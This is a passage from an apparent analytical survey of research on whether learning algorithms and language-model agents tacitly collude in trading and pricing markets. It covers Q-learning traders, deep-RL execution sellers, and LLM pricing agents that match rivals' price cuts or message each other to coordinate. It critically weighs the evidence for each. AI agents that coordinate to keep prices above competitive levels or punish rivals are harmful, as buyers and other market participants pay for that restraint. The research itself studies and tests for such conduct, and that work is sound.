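In the main low-noise experiment (ξ = 500, σu = 0.1), two Q-learning programs traded using inputs that included the previous round's price and value. Across 1,000 sessions, the profit index Δ averaged about 0.75 after learning had settled, and the programs earned about 10% more than at the Nash outcome. The study is still a working paper, which Dou and colleagues listed in July 2025 as under revision for the *American Economic Review*.

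The index alone is weaker evidence than it looks, because it was almost certain to be high unless the programs learned to compete. Each program chooses from a menu of 15 orders, spaced evenly from slightly below the cartel order to slightly above the Nash order. When traders place equal orders and λ is fixed, the index equals 1 − s², where s is 0 at the cartel order and 1 at the Nash order. If both programs place the middle order, the index is therefore 0.75, and two programs choosing at random would average about 0.68.

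A better test is whether the programs still hold back without the price. Dou and colleagues removed the last price from what the programs observe and left the menu unchanged. The index fell to zero, meaning the programs now learned to place Nash orders. This is good evidence that restraint depended on past prices, though part of the fall could come from more accurate learning. Removing the price also shrinks each program's table from 46,500 entries to 1,500, so the program updates each entry about 31 times as often.

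Dou and colleagues next tested how trained programs react to an unusual price. In round 3, they added an unexpected noise order that moved the price against both programs. They tried orders equal to 0.25%, 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% of a program's average order. The smallest produced no reaction on average. After each of the other three, both programs traded more aggressively in round 4, and the increase was similar for all three sizes. The programs were still somewhat more aggressive in round 5.

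If the programs simply tended to order more after a higher price, their reaction would have grown with the shock. A trigger would produce no reaction below some point and a roughly constant one above it. Dou and colleagues also plotted the response of rational traders who use a price-trigger strategy, and the curves look much like those of the programs. But they had chosen T = 2 to match the length of the programs' reaction, η = 0.327 to match its size after the largest shock, and ω = 2.826 to give an index of 0.75. The similar shape is therefore more informative than the similar size.

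Noise traders caused these shocks, so the programs were punishing each other when neither had deviated, as Green and Porter's firms do. Dou and colleagues also ran a forced-deviation test. In round 3, they made one trained program place a larger order than it had learned to place. It earned more in that round, and its rival earned less. In round 4, both programs traded equally aggressively on average, and both earned less than usual.

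The program that broke the pattern also took part in the punishment that followed, because neither program keeps a record of its own past orders. Both receive the same last price and the same values, so after training they react in the same way whether a noise trader, the rival or their own order moved the price.

The test shows that a program that departs from the restraint triggers a reaction that costs it money, which is the minimum for calling the outcome tacit collusion in the narrow sense. For the restraint to be an equilibrium, the reaction must also cost the program more than it earned by departing. Dou and colleagues report that the outcome does not fully meet the definition of a subgame perfect equilibrium. In their numerical tests, it was approximately a Nash equilibrium, since no small departure left a program better off. Tran and Yu later examined enforcement in an audit of their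 own Q-learners.

### How much noise the pattern survives

In the low-noise market, with an index of 0.75, a program's average order is more than 1,000 times σu. Even the smallest shock in the tests, at 0.25% of an order, was nearly three standard deviations of the ordinary noise. The programs therefore hardly face the problem that Green and Porter studied. Their situation is closer to the one in which traders can see each other's orders.

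Dou and colleagues also varied σu over a wide range. As noise increased from a very low level, the index fell at first, and fewer sessions showed the trigger pattern. Punishment was the main source of restraint up to a σu of about 3, which is only 2% or 3% of one program's average order. By a σu of about 20, the main source had become over-pruning, an error in learning that makes a program abandon aggressive orders after unlucky losses and rarely try them again. From there the index rose with noise. So when noise orders are typically a fifth as large as an informed trader's orders, the market is already too noisy for these programs to enforce restraint through punishment.

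A further experiment set ξ to 5 to represent a market with few investors who ignore news. The programs did not punish departures at either σu = 0.1 or σu = 100, which Dou and colleagues take as support for their second impossibility result. The pricing formula suggests a simpler explanation. With θ at 0.1 and ξ at 5, the market maker's estimate of v has a weight of only 0.4% in the price, so the added investors still determine λ almost by themselves. The main change is that the programs' orders are 100 times smaller while the noise orders are as large as before. A market with ξ = 5 and σu = 0.1 should therefore behave like one with ξ = 500 and σu = 10, which lies between the range where punishment dominates and the range where learning errors dominate. These runs confirm that noise undermines enforcement, but they provide little evidence about Kyle's original market.

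### How the programs learn to punish

Nothing in a Q-learning program refers to punishment, so the pattern must come from how the program updates its table entries. Dou and colleagues explain this process in stages.

At first both programs order at random. With λ = 1 and a gap of 1, a random order averages 0.29, and the best reply to that is about 0.35, slightly more than the largest order on the menu. Large orders therefore come to have the highest entries in almost every row of the table.

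As random orders become rarer, both programs therefore place large orders in most rounds. Prices move strongly towards v, and profits fall to roughly the Nash level. Sometimes a random small order leads to a more moderate price, which puts both programs in a different row. They still place large orders there, so the next price moves strongly towards v again. Over many rounds, the entries for large orders decline in all of these rows.

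In the rows that follow a moderate price, the entries for large orders eventually fall below those for small orders. Both programs then place small orders after a moderate price, which produces another moderate price. Each return to these rows brings a higher profit and leads to another row with a high value, so the ρ term in the update rule raises the entries for small orders further.

After a strong price, large orders still have the highest entries. If a rival also orders a lot after such a price, a program gains little by ordering less. An unusually strong price therefore sets off a round of large orders, which looks like punishment. Those orders can produce another strong price, so the reaction can last more than one round even though the programs remember only one.

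This account is plausible but unproven. Dou and colleagues note that no general theorem shows where several learning programs will end up in a market this complex, and they support the explanation with a simplified version of the model. The programs also seem to need to start ordering less at about the same time, because a program that cuts its orders while the other still orders a lot earns less. All the programs in the main experiment use the same algorithm with the same settings, which should help. In the earlier draft, Dou and colleagues called this similarity instrumental to the result, though not necessary.

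Hao Yang, a finance researcher who discussed Dou and colleagues' paper at a workshop on artificial intelligence in finance, found the match with theory mysterious. The traders in the theory reason about how others will respond, while a Q-learning program has no model of an opponent. He asked whether anyone can confidently say that the programs have learned the principles behind the strategy. The answer matters less for profits. If a departure from restraint reliably leads to large orders that make it unprofitable, the threat works even if neither program represents it as a threat.

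### More traders, more patience and other settings

In theory, restraint is harder to enforce with more traders. Dou and colleagues tested up to nine programs and found that, once there are at least four, the index falls as more are added.

In a 2024 draft, Dou and colleagues report that two programs earned 97% of the cartel profit and six earned 87%. They interpret this as a decline in collusion, but competition also becomes fiercer with more traders. By the benchmark formulas, traders at the Nash outcome make 89% of the cartel profit when there are two of them and only 49% when there are six. The two programs therefore earned about 9% more than at the Nash outcome, while the six earned almost 80% more. The profit index is close to 0.75 in both cases. Orders from the middle of the menu would also produce that value for any number of traders, so it would be useful to repeat the hidden-price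 test with six programs.

When Dou and colleagues made the traders more patient by raising ρ from 0.05 to 0.95 in the quiet market, the index rose, as a theory of punishment predicts. The size of the menu cannot explain this rise, because the menu does not depend on ρ. In a noisy market ρ made little difference, which fits the absence of punishment there.

The speed of learning also matters. A program with a high forgetting rate α loses what it learned from its early experiments, while one with a very low α may still be close to its starting values when the experiments end. In the 2024 draft, Dou and colleagues let the two programs use different values of α, from 0.001 to 0.1. In the quiet market, both did best when both used 0.01, which gave each an index of 0.743. Neither could gain by switching values alone.

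They then added a second layer of Q-learning that chose α from three values, based on average profit over each block of 10 million rounds. Both programs settled on 0.01 in 957 of 1,000 sessions. In this simulated market, a firm that tuned its program's learning speed purely for its own profit would thus have no reason to move away from the setting that supports restraint.

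## Large orders executed at the same time

A pension fund that must sell a large shareholding by the end of the day pushes the price down as it sells, even if it has no view on what the shares are worth. In the Kyle market it would be a noise trader. If two such funds sell the same shares on the same day, each lowers the price the other gets, and their combined proceeds are higher if neither hurries.

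### Selling to a deadline

Most research on this problem uses a model that Robert Almgren and Neil Chriss introduced at the start of the 2000s. It divides the time before the deadline into periods and gives each sale two effects on the price. The temporary impact, a, is how far each share sold lowers the price in the same period only. The permanent impact, κ, is how far it lowers the price in every later period. If all sellers together sell V shares in period t, then

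price received in period t = S − aV

price at the start of period t + 1 = S − κV + a random movement

where S is the price at the start of period t. A seller measures its cost by the implementation shortfall, which is the market value of its holding at the start minus the cash that the sale brings in. A lone seller who does not mind risk does best to sell the same amount in every period.

Now suppose that two sellers each have one unit to sell over two periods, with a = 0.002 and κ = 0.001. If seller 1 sells x in the first period and seller 2 sells y, seller 1's expected shortfall is

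ax(x + y) + (1 − x)[κ(x + y) + a(2 − x − y)]

| Outcome | Seller 1 sells first | Seller 2 sells first | Seller 1's cost | Seller 2's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-paced | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.00250 | 0.00250 |
| Seller 1 sells early | 7/12 | 1/2 | 0.00248 | 0.00254 |
| Nash | 5/9 | 5/9 | 0.00252 | 0.00252 |

If both sellers start with an even pace, seller 1 saves κ/2 per unit by moving a small amount forward, because those units avoid the lasting price fall caused by seller 2's first sale. While seller 2 keeps to the even pace, seller 1 does best to sell 7/12 of its order first, which costs seller 2 twice as much as seller 1 saves. Seller 2 has the same reason to sell early, so both end up selling 5/9 first, and each pays about 0.7% more than if both had kept to the even pace.

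The gap widens with more periods. When two sellers with q shares each follow the same schedule, each pays

κq² + (2a − κ)(v₁² + v₂² + … )

where v₁ is the amount sold in period 1, and so on. Only the second part depends on the schedule, and it is smallest when all the amounts are equal. The learning experiments below give each seller 100 shares at $10 and ten periods, with the same a and κ. Even-paced selling then costs each seller $13.00. By the same algebra, competing sellers who fix their schedules in advance each sell about 22 shares in the first period and pay $14.14. If they can adjust as they go, they sell about 27 first and pay $14.90. A seller who gets ahead has fewer shares left, which gives its rival a reason to slow down, so selling early pays even better.

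### Repeated dealing and predatory trading

*Episodic Liquidity Crises* (Carlin, Lobo and Viswanathan, 2007) uses a continuous-time version of this model to explain why large sales usually go smoothly but occasionally make prices collapse. Its traders are a few large dealers who know one another and notice when one of them has to sell.

A dealer that doesn't need to sell can still profit from a rival's forced sale. It immediately sells the same asset, which drives the price down further, and buys it back before the deadline. *Predatory Trading* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2005) showed that this makes the price overshoot and leaves the forced seller with less. In the later model, the predator gains only 50% to 80% of what the forced seller loses, because trading quickly loses money to temporary price impact. Two dealers that each expect to be the forced seller at times would therefore both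 be better off if neither preyed on the other.

Suppose each dealer has to sell with probability p in each round, and a single act of predation ends their cooperation for good. If temporary impact is very small compared with permanent impact, the formulas of Carlin and colleagues imply that the dealers can cooperate when the discount factor ρ is at least

1/(1 + p + p²)

This is 0.57 when each dealer has to sell in half of all rounds and 0.90 when each has to sell in a tenth of them. Dealers who rarely have to sell benefit less from others' restraint, so they have less reason to show restraint themselves. Higher temporary price impact also makes cooperation harder to sustain, because predation then destroys less of the dealers' joint profit.

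Cooperation also fails if one dealer needs it much more than the other. In one example, a dealer who accounts for more than 64% of the forced sales cannot get the other to hold back, however patient they both are. Carlin and colleagues suggest that a dominant dealer might therefore let a smaller one gain market share.

Very large forced sales cause cooperation to collapse. The profit from predation grows with the square of the amount the seller has to sell, while the value of future cooperation stays the same. The dealers therefore do best to spare each other when a sale is below some size, prey on each other when it is above that size, and resume cooperation afterwards. If sizes follow a normal distribution and the dealers choose the highest limit they can sustain, predation hits at most about one forced sale in six. Dealers who meet in several markets can cooperate more easily, since a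 dealer who breaks the pattern loses cooperation in all of them. But a large enough shock also makes cooperation collapse in all of them at once.

Carlin and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report on Citigroup as an example of such a breakdown. On 2 August 2004, the bank sold €11 billion of European government bonds within minutes and, according to rival traders, bought some of them back at lower prices less than an hour later. Other dealers complained that it had broken an unspoken agreement not to flood the market. The complaint suggests that human traders expected restraint from one another, though a single episode cannot show how common such understandings are.

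### Two programs that learn to sell

Programs in an anonymous market cannot tell whether others are selling or who they are. Lillo and Macrì (2024), in *Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game*, tested whether two such programs would still learn to hold back. The programs used Double Deep Q-learning, which replaces Q-learning's table with a neural network and uses a second network to evaluate the action the first one picks. Each program received the time, the number of shares it had left and the last price. The two programs trained together on 5,000 sales, then made 2,500 test sales without further learning.

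Lillo and Macrì repeated this 20 times at each of three levels of random price movement. With almost no random movement, both programs in most pairs paid less than at the Nash outcome, and many pairs came close to the cost of selling at an even pace, which Lillo and Macrì prove is the lowest joint cost. With more movement, both programs paid less than at the Nash outcome in about half of the pairs. In most of the other pairs, one program sold quickly and paid less than at the Nash outcome, while the slower one paid more. The average schedule was close to even-paced at every level of movement, partly because fast and slow sellers averaged out.

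A cost near the joint optimum is weaker evidence of coordination here than in the Kyle market. A trader that ignores its rival orders twice the cartel amount in the Kyle market, but here it sells at an even pace, exactly as a cartel would. A program that had not learned the effect of the other's sales would therefore look cooperative. The training also favoured even selling, because the programs' random experiments were centred on selling the remaining shares evenly. Lillo and Macrì found similar averages when they centred the experiments on the Nash schedule instead, which makes it less likely that the training explains the result. They did not test for punishment, and they declined to call the result tacit collusion.

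### What memory changes

In Lillo and Macrì's simulator, a coin toss decided which program traded first in each period, and each program paid temporary impact only on its own sales. In *Memory-Induced Supra-Competitive Outcomes Between Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Optimal Trade Execution*, Koulouris and Campajola (2026) instead had both programs sell simultaneously and pay temporary impact on their combined sales, as in the two-period example. They also spread the random experiments equally over all permitted amounts.

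With these changes, programs that received only the current price, the time and their own remaining shares stayed close to the Nash benchmark in ten training runs. The price hardly affected their choices. Koulouris and Campajola then redesigned the network so that the price mattered more, but most pairs still ended near the benchmark.

When each program also received the earlier prices in the same sale and its own earlier trades, many pairs instead paid less than the benchmark. They started selling at close to the Nash pace and slowed down as the record of past prices grew longer. Training them for up to 60,000 sales instead of 10,000 did not lead them to sell at an even pace or return to the Nash outcome.

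A history of prices could help a program work out what its rival has been doing, as in the Kyle market, where restraint disappeared once the programs could not see the last price. But the comparison is flawed. The reward, as Koulouris and Campajola describe it, subtracts an extra charge for the program's own temporary impact, on top of the impact already in the price. This discourages large early sales. By the algebra above, two programs that competed perfectly for this reward would pay about $13.40 each, less than the benchmark schedule's $13.66. A pair could therefore fall below the benchmark by learning to compete more accurately. The programs with a history also had a more powerful network.

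Another experiment in the same paper shows that a learning error can resemble restraint. The two programs each had to choose a whole schedule in advance, so neither could react to the other. When each paid temporary impact only on its own sales, they still paid less than at the Nash outcome. Koulouris and Campajola then fixed one program at a schedule that begins with about 19 shares, and the other, which was still learning, settled on the same schedule. They take this to mean that the learner treated the schedule as its competitive benchmark. But under the cost formula, the best reply begins with almost 30 shares, so the learner had missed a cheaper schedule.

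### A forced early sale

Koulouris and Campajola's next study, *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026), released in October, provides stronger evidence for punishment. They dropped the extra charge from the reward and compared costs with a Nash outcome in which sellers can adjust as they go. They also switched to proximal policy optimisation, which adjusts a program's behaviour directly, in small steps, and lets it sell any amount instead of choosing from a menu. The programs again received the history of the current sale, but nothing from earlier sales.

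Koulouris and Campajola trained ten pairs of programs for 40,000 sales each. In all ten pairs, both programs had lower costs than at the Nash outcome but higher costs than with even-paced selling. The programs sold less than Nash sellers in the opening periods and more later.

Koulouris and Campajola tested whether one program could gain by departing from this pattern. They averaged the learned schedules and trained a new program against a seller that always followed the average. The new program found a cheaper schedule in all ten runs. The learned restraint would therefore not last if the rival never reacted.

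They then ran a forced-deviation test on the original pairs. They made one program place the first sale from the cheaper schedule, then let it follow its own training from period 2. The other program could react only after the price had moved. It sold more than usual in periods 2 to 5 and less later, which lowered the price while the first program still had most of its shares to sell.

For comparison, Koulouris and Campajola repeated the test with a rival that kept to its usual schedule. The deviating program then paid less than if it had never deviated. The rival's learned reaction cost the deviating program more than this gain in every run, whichever program they made deviate.

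Ordinary competition would not produce this reaction. In the ten-period Nash outcome, a seller whose rival has sold one extra share in the first period sells about 0.14 shares less in the second, because the rival has less left to sell, but the trained programs sold more. Koulouris and Campajola also sampled thousands of similar schedules and found some that would have cost the reacting program less and hurt the deviator less, so the program's response was harsher than its own costs justified. On average, the reacting program paid about the same as if it had not reacted, whereas the firms that punish in Green and Porter's price wars also lose profit.

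This is fairly good evidence that a price history can lead programs to punish, but it covers a narrow case. The extra sales were less than about a tenth of a share per period, from a holding of 100. Under the price formula, a reaction that small costs the deviator at most a few cents on a sale worth $1,000. Koulouris and Campajola tested only one size of early sale, and the deviating program immediately returned to its trained behaviour. A firm looking for an advantage might sell much more at first, or keep selling quickly after the rival reacted.

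The test also used a market with almost no random price movement. In Lillo and Macrì's middle setting, the typical random movement in one period is as large as the lasting price effect of selling one whole extra share. A program in that setting would have difficulty detecting the small departures that triggered a reaction in the quiet market. Koulouris and Campajola leave larger random movements, more sellers and other deviations for future work.

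The 10,000 reported cases in which punishment outweighed the gain come from only ten pairs of programs. Each pair repeated nearly the same sale 500 times in each role, because its choices no longer varied and the noise was negligible. All ten pairs also shared a design and a training method. Programs that two firms developed separately might not behave compatibly.

Koulouris and Campajola also report that early sales like the forced one became more frequent during training, peaked after about 18,000 sales and then declined. They read the decline as a sign that punishment had begun to deter early sales. But the programs' random experiments shrank steadily over the first 30,000 sales, which would make any unusual trade rarer.

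The fixed deadline is another reason to doubt that the pattern would last. In the last period, both sellers must sell whatever they have left, so neither can reward or punish the other. Sellers who reason backwards from that point see no reason to hold back in any earlier period, so they race to sell from the start. The dealers in Carlin and colleagues' model avoid this problem because they expect to meet again. The programs have no memory of earlier sales, so they hold back only as long as neither finds the better replies that exist. A firm that kept improving its program might find them.

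### Whether slower selling harms anyone

In the ten-period example, the price has fallen by $0.20 by the time both sellers finish, however they pace their sales. Racing makes the price fall sooner and increases the temporary discounts. The buyers receive those discounts, so although restraint saves each seller up to $1.90, the buyers lose whatever the sellers save.

Whether the buyers are worse off depends on why they demand a discount. If the discount only covers the expense and risk of taking on many shares at once, slower selling reduces both, and nobody needs to lose. If there are few buyers and they charge more because the sellers are in a hurry, the sellers' saving comes out of the buyers' profit. The model cannot distinguish the two cases because it treats *a* as a fixed number. A broker that handled both orders could produce the same saving by spreading the combined sale evenly over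 the day.

Lillo and Macrì think slower selling harms other traders because prices take longer to reflect the sellers' information. This applies when the sellers know something bad about the company. When a fund without such information sells shares to pay pensions, its sales push the price away from the shares' value, so slower selling keeps the price accurate for longer.

The potential harm to outsiders is clearer when the restraint covers only a small group. The cooperating dealers in Carlin and colleagues' model spare one another, but they could still prey on anyone else who has to sell in a hurry. To avoid this, an outsider would pay the dealers to handle the sale, up to the full amount it would lose to predation. The dealers might then never have to prey on outsiders, and the outsider's loss would appear as a wide gap between the prices at which the dealers buy and sell.

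## Traders built on language models

A Q-learning program starts with no knowledge of its market and learns only from its own profits, but a language model starts with what was in its training text, which may include finance textbooks and accounts of real cartels. The language model can also read a description of the market before placing its first order.

Tran and Yu believe they were the first to put language models into the Kyle market. In each round, a model receives a plain-language description of the market, which includes one other informed trader. The description gives no formula for the price and does not mention competition, collusion or punishment. The model also receives the results of up to 30 past rounds and a note of at most 60 words that it wrote to itself in the previous round. It replies with a new note and a number, which becomes its order.

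Most of the models had no training in this market, so they could adapt only through the list of results and their own notes. Tran and Yu trained a few small models further with reinforcement learning.

A trader built on a language model could place smaller orders for reasons that do not apply to a Q-learner. It might reason that a similar model will reach the same decision, follow a rule of thumb such as halving its order when it has a rival, or copy a number from the prompt. During training, a Q-learner tries every order on its menu many times, whereas a language model mostly tries what it already tends to write, so training cannot reward a good strategy that the model almost never produces.

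### Testing whether anyone enforces the restraint

The central part of Tran and Yu's four-part audit is a forced-deviation test. They copy a running market and make one trader in the copy depart from its usual behaviour for a single round. The trader places either the most profitable order at that moment or an order that is more aggressive by two standard deviations of the noise. The original and the copy then continue with the same asset values, noise orders and random numbers for generating the models' replies. Any difference in the rival's later orders should therefore come from the departure.

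To check this, they also cloned markets without forcing a departure. For a model running on their own machines, 94% to 98% of the rival's orders were identical in the two versions. The figure was 23% to 45% for an OpenAI model, which they could access only through the company's servers, so the results for models accessed this way are noisier.

The second part uses placebos, which are traders that cannot collude. One trades alone, and another is told to consider only the current round's profit. If they order as little as the real pair, strategy is not needed to explain the pair's small orders.

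The third part changes the scale of the market. In the Kyle market, the orders in any equilibrium, competitive or collusive, grow in proportion to the noise, so the order index (0 for Nash orders, 1 for cartel orders) stays the same. A fixed rule gives a different result. Suppose two traders each order b times the asset's value, measured from its average, and let s be the typical size of the noise orders relative to the typical size of that value. With λ held at its Nash level, the index is

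4 × (1 − √2 × b/s)

If b is 0.5, the index is −1.7 at s = 0.5, 1.2 at s = 1 and 2.6 at s = 2. The same pair looks very competitive in the first market and more restrained than a cartel in the other two.

Finally, to check that the audit can detect punishment when it exists, Tran and Yu told some models to keep to a small agreed order and to trade aggressively if the other trader exceeded it. When the traders could see each other's orders, Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, responded to a breach by ordering 0.34 more per unit of value. When they could see only the total order flow, the increase was 0.06, too small to distinguish from zero. Noise set off the punishment so often that the two traders together ordered 0.97 per unit of value instead of the agreed 0.70.

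In an anonymous market this noisy, the audit can therefore miss a trader that tries to punish. But such unreliable punishment is also a weak deterrent, and the departure was still profitable in this test.

### Trading rules that resemble a cartel

The clearest false alarm came from Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model in the study, which Tran and Yu trained against copies of itself. At s = 2, it learned to order exactly the value in its prompt, so a value of 0.60 led to an order of 0.60. This is close to the cartel order in this market, 1.06 times the value, and well below the Nash order, 1.41 times the value. The order index was 1.18, and the pair earned about 1.15 times the Nash profit, roughly what a cartel would earn.

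Neither trader enforced this outcome. When one was forced to depart from it, the rival did not respond at all, and the departure would have gained 24% of a round's Nash profit. The model placed the same orders when it traded alone, although the best order is then twice the value. It also learned the same rule when its training counted only current profit. In a separate run at s = 1, the rule made the traders much more aggressive than at the Nash outcome and cut their profits to 30% of the Nash level.

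The training method helps explain why the habit lasted. It runs eight sessions with the same values and noise, then compares the profit that followed each order with the average across the eight. Once the model places the same orders in all eight sessions, the profits no longer differ and it has nothing to learn from. Qwen3-1.7B, a somewhat larger model, did not develop the habit and ended near the Nash outcome, even in a run where it could see its rival's orders and its training gave more weight to future profit.

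Tran and Yu also trained a model against a scripted trader that punished large orders. The model learned to keep its orders small, and two copies of it traded close to the cartel outcome. But neither copy punished the other for departing from that outcome, so either could have increased its profit by doing so.

Models that had no extra training and did not reason before answering barely adjusted their orders to the amount of noise trading. Qwen3-32B, trading alone, ordered 0.78 times the value at s = 0.5 and 0.83 times the value at s = 2, although its order should have quadrupled. Two copies of it had an order index of −4.8 at s = 0.5 and 1.2 at s = 2. Telling two other models how the market maker set prices barely helped.

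The Mistral-7B results show how misleading an index based on orders can be. At s = 1, a pair of Mistral-7B traders had an index of 1.07, almost exactly that of a cartel, but lost nearly four times the Nash profit per round. The pair's average order was about right for a cartel even though its individual orders were not.

Models that reasoned first did adjust to the noise. The table shows each trader's average order per unit of value at s = 2.

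| Trader | Alone | With one rival | With two rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 1.88 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.00 | 1.41 | 1.14 |
| Nash order | 2.00 | 1.41 | 1.15 |
| Cartel order | 2.00 | 1.06 | 0.77 |

GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, ordered slightly less than a cartel member would when it had one rival. A trader would also place the cartel order if it wrongly expected its rival to trade as if alone. If it expected the same of two rivals, it would see no profit left to take and order nothing. With two rivals, GPT-5.4-nano still ordered about half of what it ordered when trading alone, which suggests that it followed a rule of thumb. It earned no more than the Nash profit in either two-trader market.

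GPT-5.5, the most capable trader in the study, traded almost exactly at the Nash outcome in every case. This suggests that a more capable model does not necessarily trade with more restraint against a copy of itself, although the evidence covers only ten sessions of 60 rounds per condition, at a low reasoning setting.

Of 140 tests of traders not instructed to punish, two showed a significantly more aggressive response from the rival, while about three would be expected by chance. The 24 tests in which traders could see each other's orders are the most informative because the audit could detect punishment there, and it found none. The audit could still have missed a strategy that punishes only repeated departures, because each test lasted a single round.

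### Why two studies of Q-learners disagree

Tran and Yu also ran Q-learners and concluded that the learners do not effectively enforce restraint in trading, whereas Dou and colleagues found price-trigger strategies. The results may differ because Tran and Yu left out investors who ignore news. In the theory of Dou and colleagues, prices cannot support punishment without those investors.

Tran and Yu's main Q-learning experiment leaves little conflict to explain. It uses the plain Kyle market at s = 1, where noise orders are larger than a typical informed order. The programs reached an order index of 0.86, but a departure gained 23% of a round's Nash profit and the rival did not react to it. Programs trained to ignore the future traded even less, with an index of 1.24, so the threat of punishment cannot be the cause. The restraint vanished when Tran and Yu let each program update its estimates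 for orders it had not placed. They attribute the restraint to over-pruning, as Dou and colleagues do in noisy markets.

The disagreement is about low-noise markets. Tran and Yu ran a second experiment with σu = 0.1, modelled on the low-noise market of Dou and colleagues, and reported a Nash profit of 55.6 per round. For two traders and a typical gap of 1, the Nash profit is 1/(9λ), so the price impact λ must have been about 0.002, the same as in the market of Dou and colleagues when ξ is 500. In a plain Kyle market with the same noise, λ would be about 4.7 and the Nash profit only 0.024. The second experiment therefore seems to have included the investors who ignore news, or at least their effect on λ, so their absence cannot explain the result.

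The programs in this quiet market reacted only very weakly to departures. The rival ordered 0.41 units more per unit of value, while the Nash order is about 167 units. Neighbouring orders on the menu appear to be about 24 units apart, so in most tests the rival probably did not change its order. A departure still gained about 1% of a round's Nash profit. Even before a departure, the programs showed little restraint, with a profit index of 0.28, compared with about 0.75 in the main experiment of Dou and colleagues.

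The design of the learners is a more likely explanation. Tran and Yu used a forgetting rate (α) of 0.15, fifteen times the 0.01 that worked best for Dou and colleagues' programs in a quiet market. Their menu of orders also runs from large sales to large purchases, which leaves only one to three choices between the cartel order and the Nash order for a given value. Dou and colleagues concentrated all 15 orders around that range. Repeating the quiet-market run with α = 0.01 would be a simple way to test whether the forgetting rate is responsible. Until somebody does, the evidence for price triggers in a Kyle market depends on a particular design of learner.

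### Pricing agents that learn to match a cut

Tran and Yu found stronger signs of enforcement when two firms set prices for similar products and could see each other's past prices. Each unit cost $1 to supply, the Nash price was $1.47, and the monopoly price, which maximises joint profit, was $1.93. When one Q-learner in this game cut its price, the other punished it with a cut 1.3 times as large, and the first lost money overall.

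Tran and Yu then trained Qwen3-0.6B against three kinds of rival and paired each trained model with a copy of itself. The table shows the first run for each kind of rival. A response of 1 means the copy matched a 10% price cut in full, while a firm that cared only about current profit would match about 0.4 of it. The last column is in rounds of Nash profit.

| Rival during training | Price when paired with a copy | Profit relative to Nash | Copy's response to a 10% cut | Gain from the cut |
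|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | $1.50 | 1.05 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| One that copies its last price | $2.00 | 1.50 | 0.00 | +0.39 |
| One that often cheats | $2.00 | 1.49 | 1.00 | −0.18 |

The rival copied the model's price, which made price cuts unprofitable, so the model learned to keep its price high. The rival never cut first, so the model never had to respond to a cut. When two copies of the model competed, each could have undercut the other without consequence.

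The cheating rival undercut the monopoly price by 10% to 25% in about half of all rounds and charged the monopoly price in the rest. The model learned to copy the rival's last price. This raised the model's profit immediately, because the rival usually returned to a high price, leaving the model with the lower one. Two copies of the model therefore match each other's price cuts, which can make undercutting unprofitable even though the training never rewarded deterrence.

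The last two pairs both charge $2 in nearly every round, so their price and profit records look alike. The only way to tell the pairs apart is to force a price cut.

The enforcement is fragile. Tran and Yu repeated the training against the cheating rival nine times with different random numbers, and the copies kept prices high in seven runs. In four of those seven, a 10% price cut lost money, though only narrowly in two. In the other three, the copies matched the cut, but it still paid. In the remaining two runs, prices collapsed to cost or below. Small cuts could pay even in the runs with enforcement.

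A price war would have worked better against the cheating rival than matching its cuts. If the model answered a cut with a price well below the Nash price, the rival stopped cheating for ten rounds. But the model tried this only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 answers per run and never learned it. When Tran and Yu replaced one answer in ten with a price war, the model learned to start one itself in all four runs, though in three of them its copies did so only in situations like those where Tran and Yu had forced it. Q-learners that tried every price and had 30 times as much experience as the model discovered the price war in 49 of 50 runs.

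These results may not carry over to trading. When a rival cuts its price, a firm's best short-term response is to cut its own price somewhat, so matching the cut means going only slightly further. In the Kyle market, a trader earns the most by buying less when its rival buys more, so retaliating by buying more goes against its immediate interest. The trader also cannot see its rival's order, so it has no number to copy.

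### Models that retaliate without extra training

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reported that pricing agents built on language models keep prices above the competitive level. According to Tran and Yu, part of the evidence for punishment was that a firm's price tended to follow its rival's previous price. For GPT-4, the coefficient on the rival's previous price was about 0.10 under one prompt and 0.02 under another.

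Prices can move together in this way without punishment, because a firm that maximises current profit also follows its rival's price. Tran and Yu showed this by giving the prompts of Fish and colleagues to gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model. When they told the model to ignore future profits, its prices stayed near the Nash level, yet the coefficient was 0.21, twice that of GPT-4. This weakens the evidence for punishment but does not refute the original finding, because Tran and Yu did not test GPT-4.

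One model, GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting, did retaliate. It matched a 10% price cut in full, whereas a firm that cares only about current profit would match about 37% of it. But it reached prices close to the monopoly level in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not significantly above the Nash profit. GPT-5.2 was not tested in the trading market.

Language models may also restrain competition by dividing markets. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which firms run by language models each came to specialise in certain products without sending messages. The firms competed by choosing quantities, as traders in the Kyle market do.

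Two informed traders could do the same with two assets. With λ = 1 and a gap of 1 in each asset, a trader earns 1/4 if it has one asset to itself and 2/9 if it competes in both. Dividing the assets therefore produces the full cartel profit. However, cheating is more tempting than in an ordinary cartel, because a trader that also enters its rival's asset can earn another 1/16. That raises its profit by 25%, compared with 12.5% in an ordinary cartel. Tran and Yu's market has only one asset, so this pattern could not appear there.

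### Messages and written reasons

In a further experiment, Tran and Yu let the traders send each other a short message in every round. Excluding messages that gave the asset's value as zero, four fifths of Qwen3-8B's messages proposed acting together, but more than half proposed trading more, as in "Let's coordinate on buying." When the traders could also see each other's orders, adding messages lowered the order index from −1.4 to −6.5, and the traders lost heavily. They had agreed on the direction of the trade, which both already knew, and then each pushed the price against the other.

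*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal et al., 2025) reported the opposite effect in a simulated auction, where language models acting as sellers colluded more when they could message each other directly. The results may differ because sellers can easily see the benefit of a higher price, whereas traders who both know that an asset is cheap have to work out that they should buy less of it.

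A model's writing is also a poor guide to whether it would punish a rival. Under Tran and Yu's own pricing prompt, models mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16% of their responses, but none retaliated in the tests. The Qwen3-0.6B copies that matched each other's cuts wrote no notes. Among 382,700 notes and reasoning texts from traders without instructions to punish, the word "punish" appeared 48 times, always about the market's response to an order. The word's rarity is consistent with the absence of retaliation in the tests, but could not have established it. OpenAI hides its models' full reasoning, so Tran and Yu could read only the notes those models wrote.

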